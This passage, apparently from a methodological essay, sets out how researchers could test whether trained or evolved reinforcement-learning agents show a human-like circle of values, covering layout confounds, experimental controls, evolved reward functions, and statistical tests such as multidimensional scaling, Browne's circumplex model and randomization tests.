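With a shared layout, the result looks like a value circle even though an agent that favours A cares no more about B than about D. Visits to neighbouring sites rise together, visits to opposite sites conflict, and a two-dimensional map captures 88% of the variance.

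Placing the resources at random for each agent removes the circle. A and B are then neighbours for some agents and opposites for others, so in a large population every pair of resources has the same correlation, −0.20, which a shared budget produces by itself. The flat map's share falls to 40%. The circle returns if researchers instead correlate visits to fixed places on the ring, regardless of which resource is there. This confirms that the circle came from travel.

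Giving each agent its own layout for life lets researchers compare agents, but not study one agent's priorities, because its second-most visited resource would still be the one next to its favourite. To study those priorities, researchers have to change the layout during the agent's life.

Something similar seems to have happened in a real experiment. Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators in one version of their world with fixed pitfalls, each of which drained ten times the energy in a piece of food from an agent. In all five reported runs, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pitfalls. Kanagawa and Doya suspect this happened because food piled up around the pitfalls. The pitfalls were in the same places in every run, so the map could explain why the runs agreed. Moving the pitfalls between runs might not have helped, because uneaten food could collect around them anywhere.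 Moving them during each run would be a better test.

Researchers also have to shuffle the layout often enough during training. Otherwise, agents may behave like the agent that sometimes went to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same problem in a video game where the coin was always at the end of the level. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent go to the coin wherever it was placed.

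Other tasks need more variation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents in mazes where an unintended goal, such as reaching a corner, usually led to the same behaviour as the intended one, such as reaching the cheese. With standard training, agents in two of three tasks kept pursuing the unintended goal unless it failed in at least about 10% of the training mazes. In the third, 1% was enough. If researchers shuffle only the test maps, or only a few training maps, a circle may survive because the agents have learned places instead of resources. Shuffling the map in every training episode is safer.

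### Other controls

Shuffled layouts deal only with the map. A full study would need several other controls:

| Control | What researchers do | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled layouts | Place resources, predators and partners at random in every episode | Goals seem related because they are close together |
| Shuffled payoffs | Redraw what actions earn and cost | Goals seem related because of one set of payoffs |
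| Meaningless reward channels | Reward agents for touching coloured tiles that have no other effect | Any set of competing rewards gives the same result |
| Same goals without other agents | Replace companions with objects that take the same food | The circle depends on living with others |
| Untrained agents | Put networks with random weights through the same probes | The circle comes from bodies, sensors or probes |
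| Random environments | Draw many worlds from a wide family | The circle appears only in one kind of world |
| Blind labelling | Ask people who do not know the hypothesis to name the behaviours | Researchers chose names that fit the human circle |
| Registered predictions | Publish the predictions and methods before training | Researchers chose the runs or analyses that fit |

Researchers can't vary every payoff without changing the goals. Giving food away, for example, must leave the giver with less food, or it is no longer a sacrifice. But they can vary how much the receiver gains, how often partners meet again and how large a punishment is. If generosity conflicts with ambition only when punishments are small, the conflict is specific to those payoffs.

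The coloured tiles should be as common and as hard to reach as the things they replace. If the goals involving tiles also form a circle, we can't infer anything about the content of the goals from that shape. Only the order of the goals around the circle could then be evidence that the agents resemble people.

The effect of companions is hard to isolate because removing them also leaves a forager with more food and space. One solution is to record where the companions went and what they ate in an earlier run, then replay this with objects that do not react to the agent. Food would still disappear at the same times and places, but the agent could no longer influence, help or threaten anyone. Kanagawa and Doya's pitfall world is a less precise control because pitfalls don't move, are less deadly than predators and never increase in number. The experiment can't show which of these differences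 prevented fear from evolving.

Untrained agents are a useful comparison because behaviour can have structure without any goals. In the ring world, agents that start at different sites and wander at random will visit nearby sites most, which also produces a circle. A network with random weights is a better comparison than an agent that picks each action at random, because it can have consistent habits, such as always turning left. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a Google DeepMind system that evolves reward functions, makes a simple check of this kind by keeping an agent only if it beats a random policy on its own reward and no other agent in the population does better on that reward.

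Testing many environments shows how far a result extends. Bejjani and colleagues studied whether creatures with a built-in compass would evolve the habit of travelling inland for resources and returning to water. The habit evolved in all four runs on an island and all four on a narrow strip of land, but in only three of four beside a channel and two of four around a lake. They suggest that the first two maps were easier because walking straight east or west always led back to water. A study that used only the island would have made the habit seem more general than it was.

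If a trade-off structure appeared in all of 60 worlds drawn at random from a family, researchers could be 95% confident that it was absent from at most about 5% of that family. But whoever defines the family could fill it with worlds that favour the circle. Using a generator that other people wrote for another purpose would help, as would having several teams write one each.

People who label behaviours need to know what the agents gain from them. Someone who watched recordings of agents approaching pitfalls might call the behaviour thrill-seeking, and a researcher might then match it to the value of stimulation. If the agents stopped approaching pitfalls when there was no food nearby, the label would be wrong. Labellers should therefore see the results of tests of what the agents gain, but not the predicted order of the values.

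Registering predictions in advance matters because researchers have many choices. Suppose they have two possible tests for each of nine values and choose between them after seeing the results. That gives them 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of tests. If one swap is allowed, a random order of the nine values has only about a 0.05% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 512 sets passes could be as high as 25%. Researchers should register the goals, probes, predicted order, number of runs and rules for excluding runs.

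Bolouri and colleagues took similar precautions when testing whether evolved behaviours were useful for new tasks. They fixed ten tasks before evolution began, then picked 15 surviving agents at random from each final population without looking at how well they did on the tasks.

### Searching for rewards instead of writing them

Even with these controls, the agents would have goals that someone wrote for them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts this with animals, whose motivation comes ultimately from evolution.

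The idea of searching for rewards in a similar way goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They separate fitness, which measures how successful an agent's life was, from reward, which the agent learns from while it lives. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here *h* is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function *r*, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over a chosen set of environments.

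In one experiment, food lay in one corner of a small grid and water in another, with the corners chosen at random for each agent. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best one gave these rewards:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
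| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

A hungry agent was better off if it was not also thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst in hungry agents. But the penalty had to be small, because agents that found relief from thirst too rewarding did not eat often enough.

A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of each agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes from the start, so the agents had already learned how to get the food when it appeared.

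Nobody decided in advance that agents should care about water or boxes, but the relation that the search found between goals was one the designers had built into the world. They wrote the rule that thirst prevents eating, so agents had to meet both needs together.

### Rewards that change over generations

Later simulations replaced the search with birth, death and inheritance. In Kanagawa and Doya's world, each animal inherited, with small random changes, four weights that set how rewarding it was to eat, to move, to be near prey and to be near predators. Newborns inherited no behaviour, so each had to learn from these rewards. The prey went through about 500 generations.

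In three of five runs under the standard conditions, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which Kanagawa and Doya call fear. In the other two, most prey were attracted to predators and strongly attracted to other prey. In one run, two family lines had different strategies. One stayed in groups and feared predators less, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply.

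This is close to a trade-off among goals whose weights nobody set, but its direction depended on what was compared. Of the two family lines, the one with more fear was less attracted to other prey. When Kanagawa and Doya gave predators larger mouths, which made them better hunters, fear and attraction to other prey both became stronger. Researchers using random environments should therefore separate correlations within worlds from those between worlds, as they would for populations.

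*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025, University of Oxford) describes a simulated population that revises its own reward function. Its creatures, called Ents, start with seven rewards, including ones for eating, reproducing and collecting coins. Each Ent inherits from its mother a weight for each reward and an expectation of how much of that reward it should have collected by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, it compares its own total for each reward with this expectation. Its child gets a slightly higher weight for that reward if the total is above the expectation and a slightly lower one if it is below. Ents with more offspring have more influence on the population's rewards.

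Bailey tested this by steadily increasing the supply of coins, which were useless but initially rewarding. With fixed rewards, all 80 populations died out, because the Ents spent too much time collecting coins. When the Ents could revise their rewards but their bodies did not evolve, 18 of 22 populations survived. The average weight on coins in the surviving populations fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04. When their bodies could evolve as well, all 12 populations facing the faster increase in coins died out.

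In another experiment, coins supplied energy and made reproduction more likely. The weight on coins rose to its maximum of 1, while the weight on ordinary food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or less. Bailey did not specify this trade-off directly, but had made coins a substitute for food.

The study can't show whether individual Ents have different priorities, because they all shared one policy. The designer's influence also remains in the list of rewards, which Bailey calls "somewhat arbitrary". An Ent could lose interest in coins, which were on the list, but could not come to care about anything missing from it. Bailey also adjusted the starting weights by trial and error until populations survived, and kept the weight on pain fixed throughout.

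### Agents that evolve without rewards

Bejjani and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute removed the list of rewards. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article published by the institute, shows one of their worlds with 1024 × 1024 cells and 10,000 agents. The researchers report populations of more than 60,000.

Each agent has its own small neural network, which starts with random weights and never learns. The agent needs water, energy and a material called biomass, and can copy itself once it has enough. Its offspring's network is a copy with random changes. Agents that gather resources well leave more offspring, so their behaviour spreads.

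In one world, a beach lay beside an ocean. Agents that wandered inland often failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. Without a compass, this could slowly drain the ocean of biomass until the population starved. Agents with a compass evolved the habit of walking inland, eating the biomass and returning to the water. On the three largest maps, the habit evolved in all 12 runs with a compass but in only one of 12 without. It was also less reliable in 64 small worlds than in four large ones with the same total area.

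Bejjani and colleagues showed that purposeful-looking behaviour can evolve without any reward. But they mainly reported averages for whole populations, such as how often agents ate or attacked, which don't reveal a trade-off structure. These averages can also mislead. Some agents without vision killed more often per attack than agents with vision, but sometimes only because they had crowded together in one place.

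Evolution takes some decisions away from the designer but leaves many others:

| Study | What the designer no longer sets | What the designer still sets |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Which reward function agents learn from | Fitness, environments and the possible rewards |
| Kanagawa and Doya | The weights on four rewards | The four rewards, food supply, energy costs and predators' abilities |
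| Bailey | Later changes to six of seven weights | All seven rewards, the starting weights and the rule for revising them |
| Bejjani and colleagues | All rewards | Terrain, resources, senses, actions, attack damage and mutation rate |

The reward functions in *Habitats* evolve, but one language model decides what to change and another writes the new code. The agents never see human text, but their goals come from models trained on it. Any human-like trade-offs they show could therefore come from human data, which makes them poor subjects for this test, as language models are.

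Even in the Kempner worlds, the designers decided what survival required. An agent that can attack but has no action for giving food away can become aggressive, but it has no direct way to be generous. A population study would need to give agents actions for helping, warning, exploring and hiding, without making any of them necessary for survival. It would also need to vary the payoffs of these actions across worlds, as it would any other payoffs.

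Shared ancestry can also produce misleading correlations. If a population splits into two family lines, any two traits that differ between them will be correlated, even if one has no effect on the other. Researchers should therefore evolve many separate populations, including some in which the program picks parents at random, regardless of how well they gather resources. Any structure in those random-parent populations comes from ancestry and chance, because natural selection is absent. The computing time is reasonable. A 256 × 256 world in which agents can see and attack takes about 2.4 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so 250 populations would take 25 days.

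## Testing for a circle and comparing it with the human one

After training and probing the agents, researchers must test whether the goals form a circle and whether their order around it matches the human one. The goals could form a perfect circle in an order that no human sample shows. Researchers also need to analyze the data carefully, because some common methods produce a circle even when the data contain none.

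### Step 1: Build the table

Each row of the table is one separately trained agent, and each column is one behaviour, such as how much food the agent gives up to help a familiar partner. An agent's score is its average over all trials of the task that measures that behaviour. If researchers measure each value with two unrelated tasks, they should keep the two columns separate at first so they can check whether the tasks agree. Scores on the two benevolence tasks, for example, should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for distant values.

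To check that the scores are reliable, researchers can split each agent's trials at random into two halves and correlate the halves across agents. If the halves correlate at *r*, the reliability of the full set is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.60 means a reliability of 0.75. Noise shrinks every correlation in the table:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

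Suppose two neighbouring goals truly correlate at 0.81. If both scores have a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.73. If one score's reliability is only 0.4, the observed correlation falls to 0.49, and the goals look further apart than they are. This can make a real circle fail step 6, which compares correlations directly. Researchers should therefore run more trials of the noisier probes until all the scores are about equally reliable. They also have to drop any behaviour that hardly varies between agents, because it can't correlate with anything.

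### Step 2: Decide whether to centre the scores

Centring each agent's scores makes them add up to zero, so each goal's covariances with the other goals must add up to minus its own variance. Some correlations will therefore be negative whatever the agents do.

The effect is easy to calculate if all the goals have the same variance and the same average correlation with the rest. Centring then changes a correlation *r* to

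r′ = (r − m)/(1 − m)

Here *m* is the average of one row of the correlation table, including the goal's correlation of 1 with itself. In this invented example with six goals, *m* is 0.63:

| Steps apart on the circle | Raw correlation | Correlation after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| 3 (opposites) | 0.40 | −0.64 |

The raw correlations are all positive, as they might be if some agents were better at everything. Centring makes the weakest of them look like a strong conflict. If every pair had correlated at 0.50 instead, centring would have moved every pair to −0.20. The order of the correlations is more trustworthy than their signs, because in this example neighbours correlate most and opposites least both before and after centring. In real data, though, centring can also change the order, because some goals correlate more with the rest than others do.

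Psychologists disagree about whether to centre people's ratings. Schwartz argues that researchers should, because trade-offs between values guide behaviour and only relative importance captures those trade-offs. Rudnev's *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* (2020) likewise connects centring to the definition of values as ordered priorities. There is also a statistical argument for centring, which made most tests for a circle more effective in the simulations in Acton and Revelle's *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure* (2004).

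Borg and Bardi argue against routinely centring ratings, which means subtracting each person's average. In their six samples, these averages correlated at 0.978 or more with the first principal component, the dimension that captures the most variance, so centring removes almost all of that dimension. When they forced the values onto a perfect circle, centred ratings always fitted better than raw ones, but raw ratings always fitted slightly or clearly better when the values could lie anywhere on the map. Centring may therefore explain some of the roundness of published value maps.

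The dispute over centring is partly different for agents, because an agent has no tendency to agree with every question, so its average score reflects skill, resources or luck. The human evidence mainly supports a claim about relative priorities, which favours centred scores for the main comparison. But researchers should also report the raw results, and centre the null models' scores in the same way as the agents' scores.

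Centring also causes a technical problem because, once each row adds up to zero, any eight of the nine scores determine the ninth. *Factor analysis of ipsative data* explains that standard factor methods then fail because the covariance matrix is singular (it has no inverse). Researchers can avoid this by using raw scores in step 4, where the model has a separate term for the general level.

### Step 3: Draw a map

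Multidimensional scaling first turns correlations into distances. One common formula is √(1 − r), which gives a distance of 0.71 for goals that correlate at 0.5 and 1.22 for goals that correlate at −0.5. A program then arranges the goals on a flat map so that the distances between them match these values as closely as possible. It reports the remaining mismatch as "stress", which is 0 for a perfect map.

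According to an old rule of thumb, a stress of 0.05 is good, 0.10 fair and 0.20 poor. But stress tends to rise with the number of points, so Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw, in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, recommend comparing it with the stress of maps drawn from random or shuffled distances. In one of their examples, a map of nine ratings of managers had a stress of 0.241, but it needed a stress below 0.22 to count as better than chance, based on 500 sets of random distances. They also advise starting the program from many random positions, because it can get stuck on a map that is not the best one.

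A map that passes this check is better than noise, but the check doesn't show that the goals form a circle. The choice of program can also affect the map's shape. Hughes and Lowe (2002), in *Artefactual Structure from Least Squares Multidimensional Scaling*, drew 1,000 random points from cubes with 5, 10, 30 and 100 dimensions, then mapped them in two. A program that compared ordinary distances spread the points evenly, while one that compared squared distances arranged them in a ring, which was already clear with 10 dimensions. The second method is the basis of ALSCAL, the scaling program in the widely used statistics package SPSS.

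Hughes and Lowe also prove why this happens. A flat map can't preserve all the distances in data with many dimensions, so the program can only approximate them. When it compares squared distances, the best fit puts every point at nearly the same distance from the centre. The effect might be different on a map of goals, because nine goals are far fewer than 1,000 points. But goals that only share a budget vary in many dimensions, so researchers should use ordinary distances and map some budget-sharing null agents for comparison.

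A line can also bend into something like a circle. EMBL's *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* (2024) maps 41 evenly spaced points on a line. The map is straight when it uses their true distances, but becomes a horseshoe when large distances are understated. This could also happen with agents that forage along a shore with seven kinds of food in a row. If each agent uses only two or three neighbouring kinds, pairs of foods four places apart and pairs six places apart may both have almost no users in common. Their correlations will then be about the same, and the map will bend.

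In a horseshoe, the two ends look close together on the map although their correlation is no higher than that of other distant pairs. The human circle closes between power and security, so researchers should look up the correlation between those two in the table instead of judging it from the map. They should also redraw the map with one goal left out at a time, to see whether the order of the rest depends on any single goal.

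### Step 4: Fit a circle and its rivals

The statistician Michael Browne published a model in 1992 that tests for a circle directly. It predicts the correlation between goals *i* and *j* from the angle between them:

rᵢⱼ = cᵢcⱼ[b₀ + b₁ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + b₂ cos 2(θᵢ − θⱼ) + …]

- θᵢ is the position of goal *i* on the circle, as an angle. Only differences between angles matter, so one goal is fixed at zero.
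- cᵢ² is the communality of goal *i*, which is the share of its variance that it has in common with the other goals under the model. The rest is noise or belongs to that goal alone.
- b₀ is the general level that all the goals share, such as skill.
- b₁, b₂ and so on set how quickly correlation falls with the angle. None of the *b* values is negative, and they add up to 1.

A program searches for the parameter values that best reproduce the observed correlations. *Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations Using Network Analysis* points out that this tests a more specific claim than a map does, because a map assumes only that two dimensions are enough.

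The following correlations are invented. They show how six goals might correlate across agents, using raw scores:

| | Power | Achievement | Stimulation | Universalism | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.50 | | | | |
| Stimulation | −0.04 | 0.40 | | | |
| Universalism | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.29 | | |
| Benevolence | −0.25 | −0.42 | −0.08 | 0.52 | |
| Security | 0.31 | 0.03 | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.38 |

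The simplest version of the model spaces the goals evenly, 60 degrees apart in the human order, gives them all the same communality and uses a single cosine. Neighbours in the table correlate at 0.40 on average, goals two steps apart at −0.10, and opposites at −0.35. The cosines of 60, 120 and 180 degrees are 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so the curve that fits these averages is

r = 0.15 + 0.50 cos(angle)

The curve reaches 0.65 at an angle of zero. This value is the communality, which means that about 65% of the variance in each goal belongs to the common pattern. Dividing by 0.65 removes the effect of the remaining 35% and gives a *b*₀ of 0.23, a *b*₁ of 0.77 and a correlation of −0.54 between opposites. The earlier figures for opposite values in the eight human clusters include the same correction.

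A good fit means little unless other patterns fit worse. *Testing for patterns and structures in covariance and correlation matrices* (2023) notes that researchers can test equal correlations as a hypothesis of their own, alongside the circle. Here are four models fitted to the invented table:

| Model | What would produce the pattern | Free numbers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations equal | One shared budget | 1 | 0.31 |
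| Two clusters (the first three goals and the last three) | Two groups of interchangeable goals | 2 | 0.25 |
| One factor | A single trade-off | 6 | 0.20 |
| Evenly spaced circle | Two independent trade-offs and a general level | 2 | 0.09 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and observed correlations. The circle has the smallest error, although the one-factor model has three times as many free parameters. The two clusters in the table are the best possible two-way split.

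With 250 agents, the typical correlation would differ from its true value by about 0.06 by chance alone. An error of 0.09 therefore suggests that the goals are not quite evenly spaced. Schwartz's theory doesn't require even spacing or equal communalities, as Steinmetz and colleagues point out, so the next step would be to let both vary.

This test needs more goals. With five, the full model has 10 free parameters for 10 correlations, so the data can't test it. With six, it has at least 12 for only 15 correlations. With nine, it has 18 for 36 correlations, which leaves 18 degrees of freedom.

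For the full model, researchers usually report the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), the measure of misfit that Steinmetz and colleagues used:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df)/(df × (N − 1))]

Here χ² measures the total mismatch, *df* is the degrees of freedom and *N* is the number of agents. If χ² is smaller than *df*, the misfit is set to zero. With 250 agents, nine goals and a χ² of 40, the misfit is 0.07, just above the usual limit of 0.06.

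That limit should not decide whether the circle fits. The software guide *evaluating circumplex structure* notes that such limits are conventions and that this measure tends to reject true models when samples are small. Measures of fit can also disagree. In the study of aspirations, the circle scored a good 0.937 on an index whose best value is 1, but its RMSEA was a poor 0.104. A better check is to simulate many samples of 250 agents from the fitted circle and see how often their misfit is at least as large as the misfit in the real data. If this happens often, the data give no reason to reject the circle.

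Clusters are the hardest alternative to rule out, because tight clusters spaced around a ring look much like a circle on a map. Acton and Revelle compared ten statistical criteria on simulated data, and four could distinguish goals spread around a circle from goals bunched into clusters. One of them, the gap test, checks for large empty spaces between neighbouring goals. Another rotates the axes and checks whether the goals line up better with some axes than others, which happens with clusters but not with a true circle.

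In *circ.tests*, Revelle provides software for four of the most useful criteria and recommends comparing the results with simulated circles and clusters. He says elsewhere that no single criterion is sufficient but the four together work very well. His default simulations use 16 to 72 variables, so researchers studying nine goals would need to run their own.

### Step 5: Look inside single agents

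Unfolding, the method that places individuals and goals on one map, can show whether single agents' priorities follow the circle.

The method needs distances, so researchers subtract each score from a constant. For people, the constant is usually the top of the rating scale, which puts a value with the highest possible rating at a distance of zero. The exchange rates that measure an agent's goals have no fixed maximum, and Borg and Bardi warn that too large a constant creates a circle by itself.

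Suppose an agent scores 6 on one goal and 2 on another. Subtracting these scores from a constant of 6 gives distances of 0 and 4, while subtracting them from 100 gives 94 and 98. With a constant that large, every agent is about equally far from every goal, and the program can fit these distances by putting the goals on a circle and all the agents at its centre. The fit looks excellent but is not evidence that the goals form a circle. Researchers should use the highest score in the table as the constant, and repeat the analysis after shuffling each agent's scores among the goals.

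Centring matters here too. The circle in students' raw ratings appeared only in three dimensions, so an unfolding map of raw agent scores may also need a third dimension, for general skill.

A simpler method is to fit a wave to one agent at a time. Etzel, Lüdtke and colleagues (2018), in *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families*, did this for the job interests of teenagers and their parents. Adapted to agents, the formula is

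score on goal *k* = τ + α cos(θₖ − δ) + remainder

Here τ is the agent's average score, α is how sharply its priorities differ, δ is the direction of its strongest priority, and θₖ is the position of goal *k* on the human circle. If the agent follows the circle, the wave will account for most of the variation in its scores. With nine evenly spaced goals, the wave would account for about 25% of the variation on average even if the scores were random, so only a much higher figure is evidence that the agent follows the circle.

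### Step 6: Compare the order with the human one

With *n* goals there are (n − 1)!/2 circular orders, so the chance that a random order matches the human one falls quickly as goals are added:

| Goals | Possible orders | Chance of an exact match | Chance if one swap of neighbours is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 12 | 8.3% | 50% |
| 6 | 60 | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| 7 | 360 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
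| 9 | 20,160 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.0006% | 0.006% |

An exact match first becomes significant at the usual 5% level with six goals. If researchers allow one swap, they need seven.

Reading a single order from a map discards information, because some goals may be nearly tied. Hubert and Arabie's 1987 randomization test uses all the correlations instead. *The Structural Validity of Holland's R-I-A-S-E-C Model* (du Toit and de Bruin, 2002) describes the test for six types of job interest that the psychologist John Holland placed in a circle.

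With six goals, the human order implies 72 predictions. Each of the six correlations between neighbours should be higher than each of the six between goals two steps apart, which gives 36 predictions. All twelve should also be higher than the three correlations between opposite goals, which gives another 36. Researchers count how many predictions are correct. They then attach the six names to the goals in all 720 possible ways and count again each time. The *p*-value is the proportion of these labellings that get at least as many predictions right as the real one.

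In the invented table, 71 of the 72 predictions are correct. The exception is that power and benevolence, two steps apart, correlate at −0.25, slightly lower than stimulation and security, which are opposites and correlate at −0.23. Only 12 of the 720 labellings do as well, and they are all rotations or mirror images of the human order. The *p*-value is 12/720, or 0.017, the lowest possible with six goals.

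Researchers also report a correspondence index, which is the number of correct predictions minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. Here it is (71 − 1)/72, or 0.97. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

If the names "power" and "achievement" were exchanged in the table, the agents' order would differ from the human one by a single swap. Only 59 predictions would then be correct, and the index would fall to 0.64. The result would still be significant (*p* = 0.033), because only the agents' true order and the human order would fit that well. This swap lowers the index less than other swaps would, since power and achievement have similar correlations with the other goals.

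A significant result can therefore hide a mediocre match. Du Toit and de Bruin found stronger examples when they tested Holland's circle on four groups of young Black South Africans:

| Group | Correct predictions out of 72 | Index | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Cape men | 53 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Eastern Cape women | 52 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| North West men | 48 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| North West women | 47 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

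The two groups with the worst match were the only ones with significant results. This is possible because the *p*-value, unlike the index, depends on how well other labellings of the same data fit the circle. Du Toit and de Bruin concluded that none of the groups fitted the circle well, partly because the benchmark for American samples was 0.70. Researchers studying agents should likewise compare the index with its range in human samples.

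A map can look circular and still fail the test. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, language models rated 1,636 Chinese occupations on Holland's six types. The resulting map looked roughly circular, and on average adjacent types correlated most and opposite types least. But the index was 0.653 with a *p*-value of 0.136, meaning that about 14% of random labellings would fit at least as well.

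Passing the test shows only that the human labels fit the pattern better than most other labels would. It doesn't prove that there is a circle, because clusters of neighbouring values can pass too. In *The structure of vocational interests in Germany*, the test supported both Holland's circle and two models that arranged the same interests in a hierarchy, while model fitting supported only the circle. Step 4 therefore has to come first.

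Arranging nine goals in a circle gives 486 predictions about which of two correlations is higher, and a computer can easily check all 20,160 possible orders. Researchers should run the test on both raw and centred scores, because centring can change which correlation is higher.

### Step 7: Compare the positions

Two circles can have the same order but different spacing. To compare positions, researchers use Procrustes rotation, which turns, flips and resizes the agents' map until it lies as close as possible to the human one. They then calculate Tucker's congruence coefficient:

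φ = Σxy/√(Σx² × Σy²)

Here *x* and *y* are matching coordinates on the two maps, measured from the centre, and the sums cover every coordinate of every goal. Identical maps score 1. By convention, Chen and Ye call maps fairly similar if they score from 0.85 to 0.94, and equal at 0.95 or more.

The conventional limits are loose for circles. If nine goals are evenly spaced and two neighbours swap places, each is 40 degrees out of position and the other seven are correct. The coefficient is then (7 + 2 cos 40°)/9, or 0.95. Two separate swaps give 0.90, so circles rated "fairly similar" can differ in the positions of four of the nine goals. Three swaps give 0.84.

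The coefficient can also be high when opposite goals don't conflict. Chen and Ye's map of the four broad groups of values in people's writing scored 0.96, even though the groups that should oppose each other were positively correlated. *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* warns that the limits are mostly rules of thumb, and that significance tests often accept coefficients below 0.80 even for patterns known to differ.

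Instead of relying on fixed limits, researchers can put null models through all seven steps. Each null model should fail at a particular point:

| Null model | What should give it away |
|---|---|
| Scores shuffled among agents, separately for each goal | The map is no better than one from random distances |
| Goals that only share a budget | Equal correlations fit as well as a circle |
| Agents that differ along one trade-off | One factor fits as well as a circle |
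| Goals in separate clusters | The gap and rotation tests find bunching |
| A real circle in a random order | The order test finds no match with people |

Researchers can simulate each null model 1,000 times and report how often it passes every step by chance. They should do the same with human samples of the same size to find out how often the analysis misses a pattern that people are known to have. They should also put the agents from the experimental controls, such as untrained networks, through the same steps.

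### How many agents, and what counts as one

The minimum of 250 agents, based on the size of a typical human sample, is also large enough to put most goals in order around the circle. In the earlier example of ten goals whose two trade-offs account for 60% of each goal's variance, neighbours correlate at 0.49 and goals two steps apart at 0.19. With 250 agents, this difference is about four times its standard error, so chance will almost never reverse it. With 50 agents, it is less than twice its standard error, and roughly one comparison in 20 will be reversed.

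Researchers need more agents to determine the order of goals that lie closer together. In one of the human clusters, even 17,077 people were not enough to settle the order of hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Before training any agents, researchers should simulate agents with a human-like circle and realistic noise, then check how many they need for the analysis to find the circle in, say, 90% of attempts.

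When comparing agents, the sample size is the number of separate training runs, not the number of episodes. Suppose researchers train ten agents and record 1,000 episodes from each. If they treat the 10,000 episodes as independent, they will calculate a standard error of 0.01 for a correlation. But there are only ten agents to compare, so the standard error is about 0.33, and two unrelated goals would correlate at 0.5 or more, in either direction, about one time in seven. Recording more episodes would make each agent's score more precise, but the sample size would still be ten.

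Two behaviors can also be positively correlated across agents but negatively correlated across one agent's episodes. More skilled agents may both eat and explore more, yet for any one agent, an episode spent mostly eating leaves less time to explore. A table that mixes the two levels could show a positive correlation, a negative one, or none.

*Value Faces* (2026) has a large gap between the two counts, with 5,869 pieces of conversation from only 79 chat logs, or about 74 pieces per log. It correlated the values expressed in these pieces. The average correlation fell steadily with distance on Schwartz's circle, from 0.28 for neighbours to −0.19 for opposites, and the pattern barely changed after centring each participant's ratings. The result is good evidence about which values people express together in conversation, but with so few logs it is much weaker evidence about how people differ.

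Agents trained in the same population are not fully independent cases, so researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole populations. They can draw populations at random from their data, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, and then repeat the analysis on the new sample. They should repeat both steps until they have analyzed a thousand samples. If security lies between conformity and power in 950 of them, its position is well supported. If it does so in only 600, researchers should report its position as uncertain.

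## What each possible result would show

If agents match the human circle, the cause could be competition between goals, living among others, chance or the designer's choices. If they don't match, they may really differ from people, or the experiment may have been too weak to find a match. The table below compares six possible results with the four accounts of the circle.

| Result | Gains | Loses | Rival reading that remains |
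|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | Human-specific and measurement accounts, slightly | Social and general accounts | The study could not have found a structure |
| Structure that is not circular | Human-specific and measurement accounts, slightly | Social and general accounts | The world offered only one strong trade-off |
| A circle in a different order | Human-specific and measurement accounts | Social and general accounts, as explanations of the human order | The payoffs set the order, or the behaviours have the wrong labels |
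| The human order only in social populations | Social account | The other three | The designer built the order into the social world |
| The human order in solitary agents too | General account | Human-specific and measurement accounts, and partly the social one | Solitary agents have so few comparable goals that the match is luck |
| The human order in null models as well | Measurement account | None | The fault lies in this study's own probes or analysis |

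A circle in a different order from the human one would be most informative if researchers repeated the study in worlds written by several teams. If the same non-human order kept appearing, competition between goals would seem to produce that order, and the human order would need an explanation specific to humans. If every world gave a different order, each world's payoffs would be the likely cause. The human order might then also come from payoffs that most human societies share.

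If a human-like order of values appears only in social populations, that is weaker evidence against the general account than it seems, because solitary agents can't show most of the circle. A fair comparison uses only goals that both kinds of agent can pursue. The result may also be mixed, with the general account right about one axis and the social account right about the other.

If a null model reproduces the human order, the cause depends on which null model it is. Shuffled scores contain no information about which goals are neighbours, so if they repeatedly give the human order, the analysis must be producing it. For example, a mapping program might do this if it started from the expected layout. Human studies that used the same program would then need checking too. If untrained networks show the order, the agents' bodies, sensors or probes are the more likely cause, and the human evidence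 is unaffected.

### How far a match should change our minds

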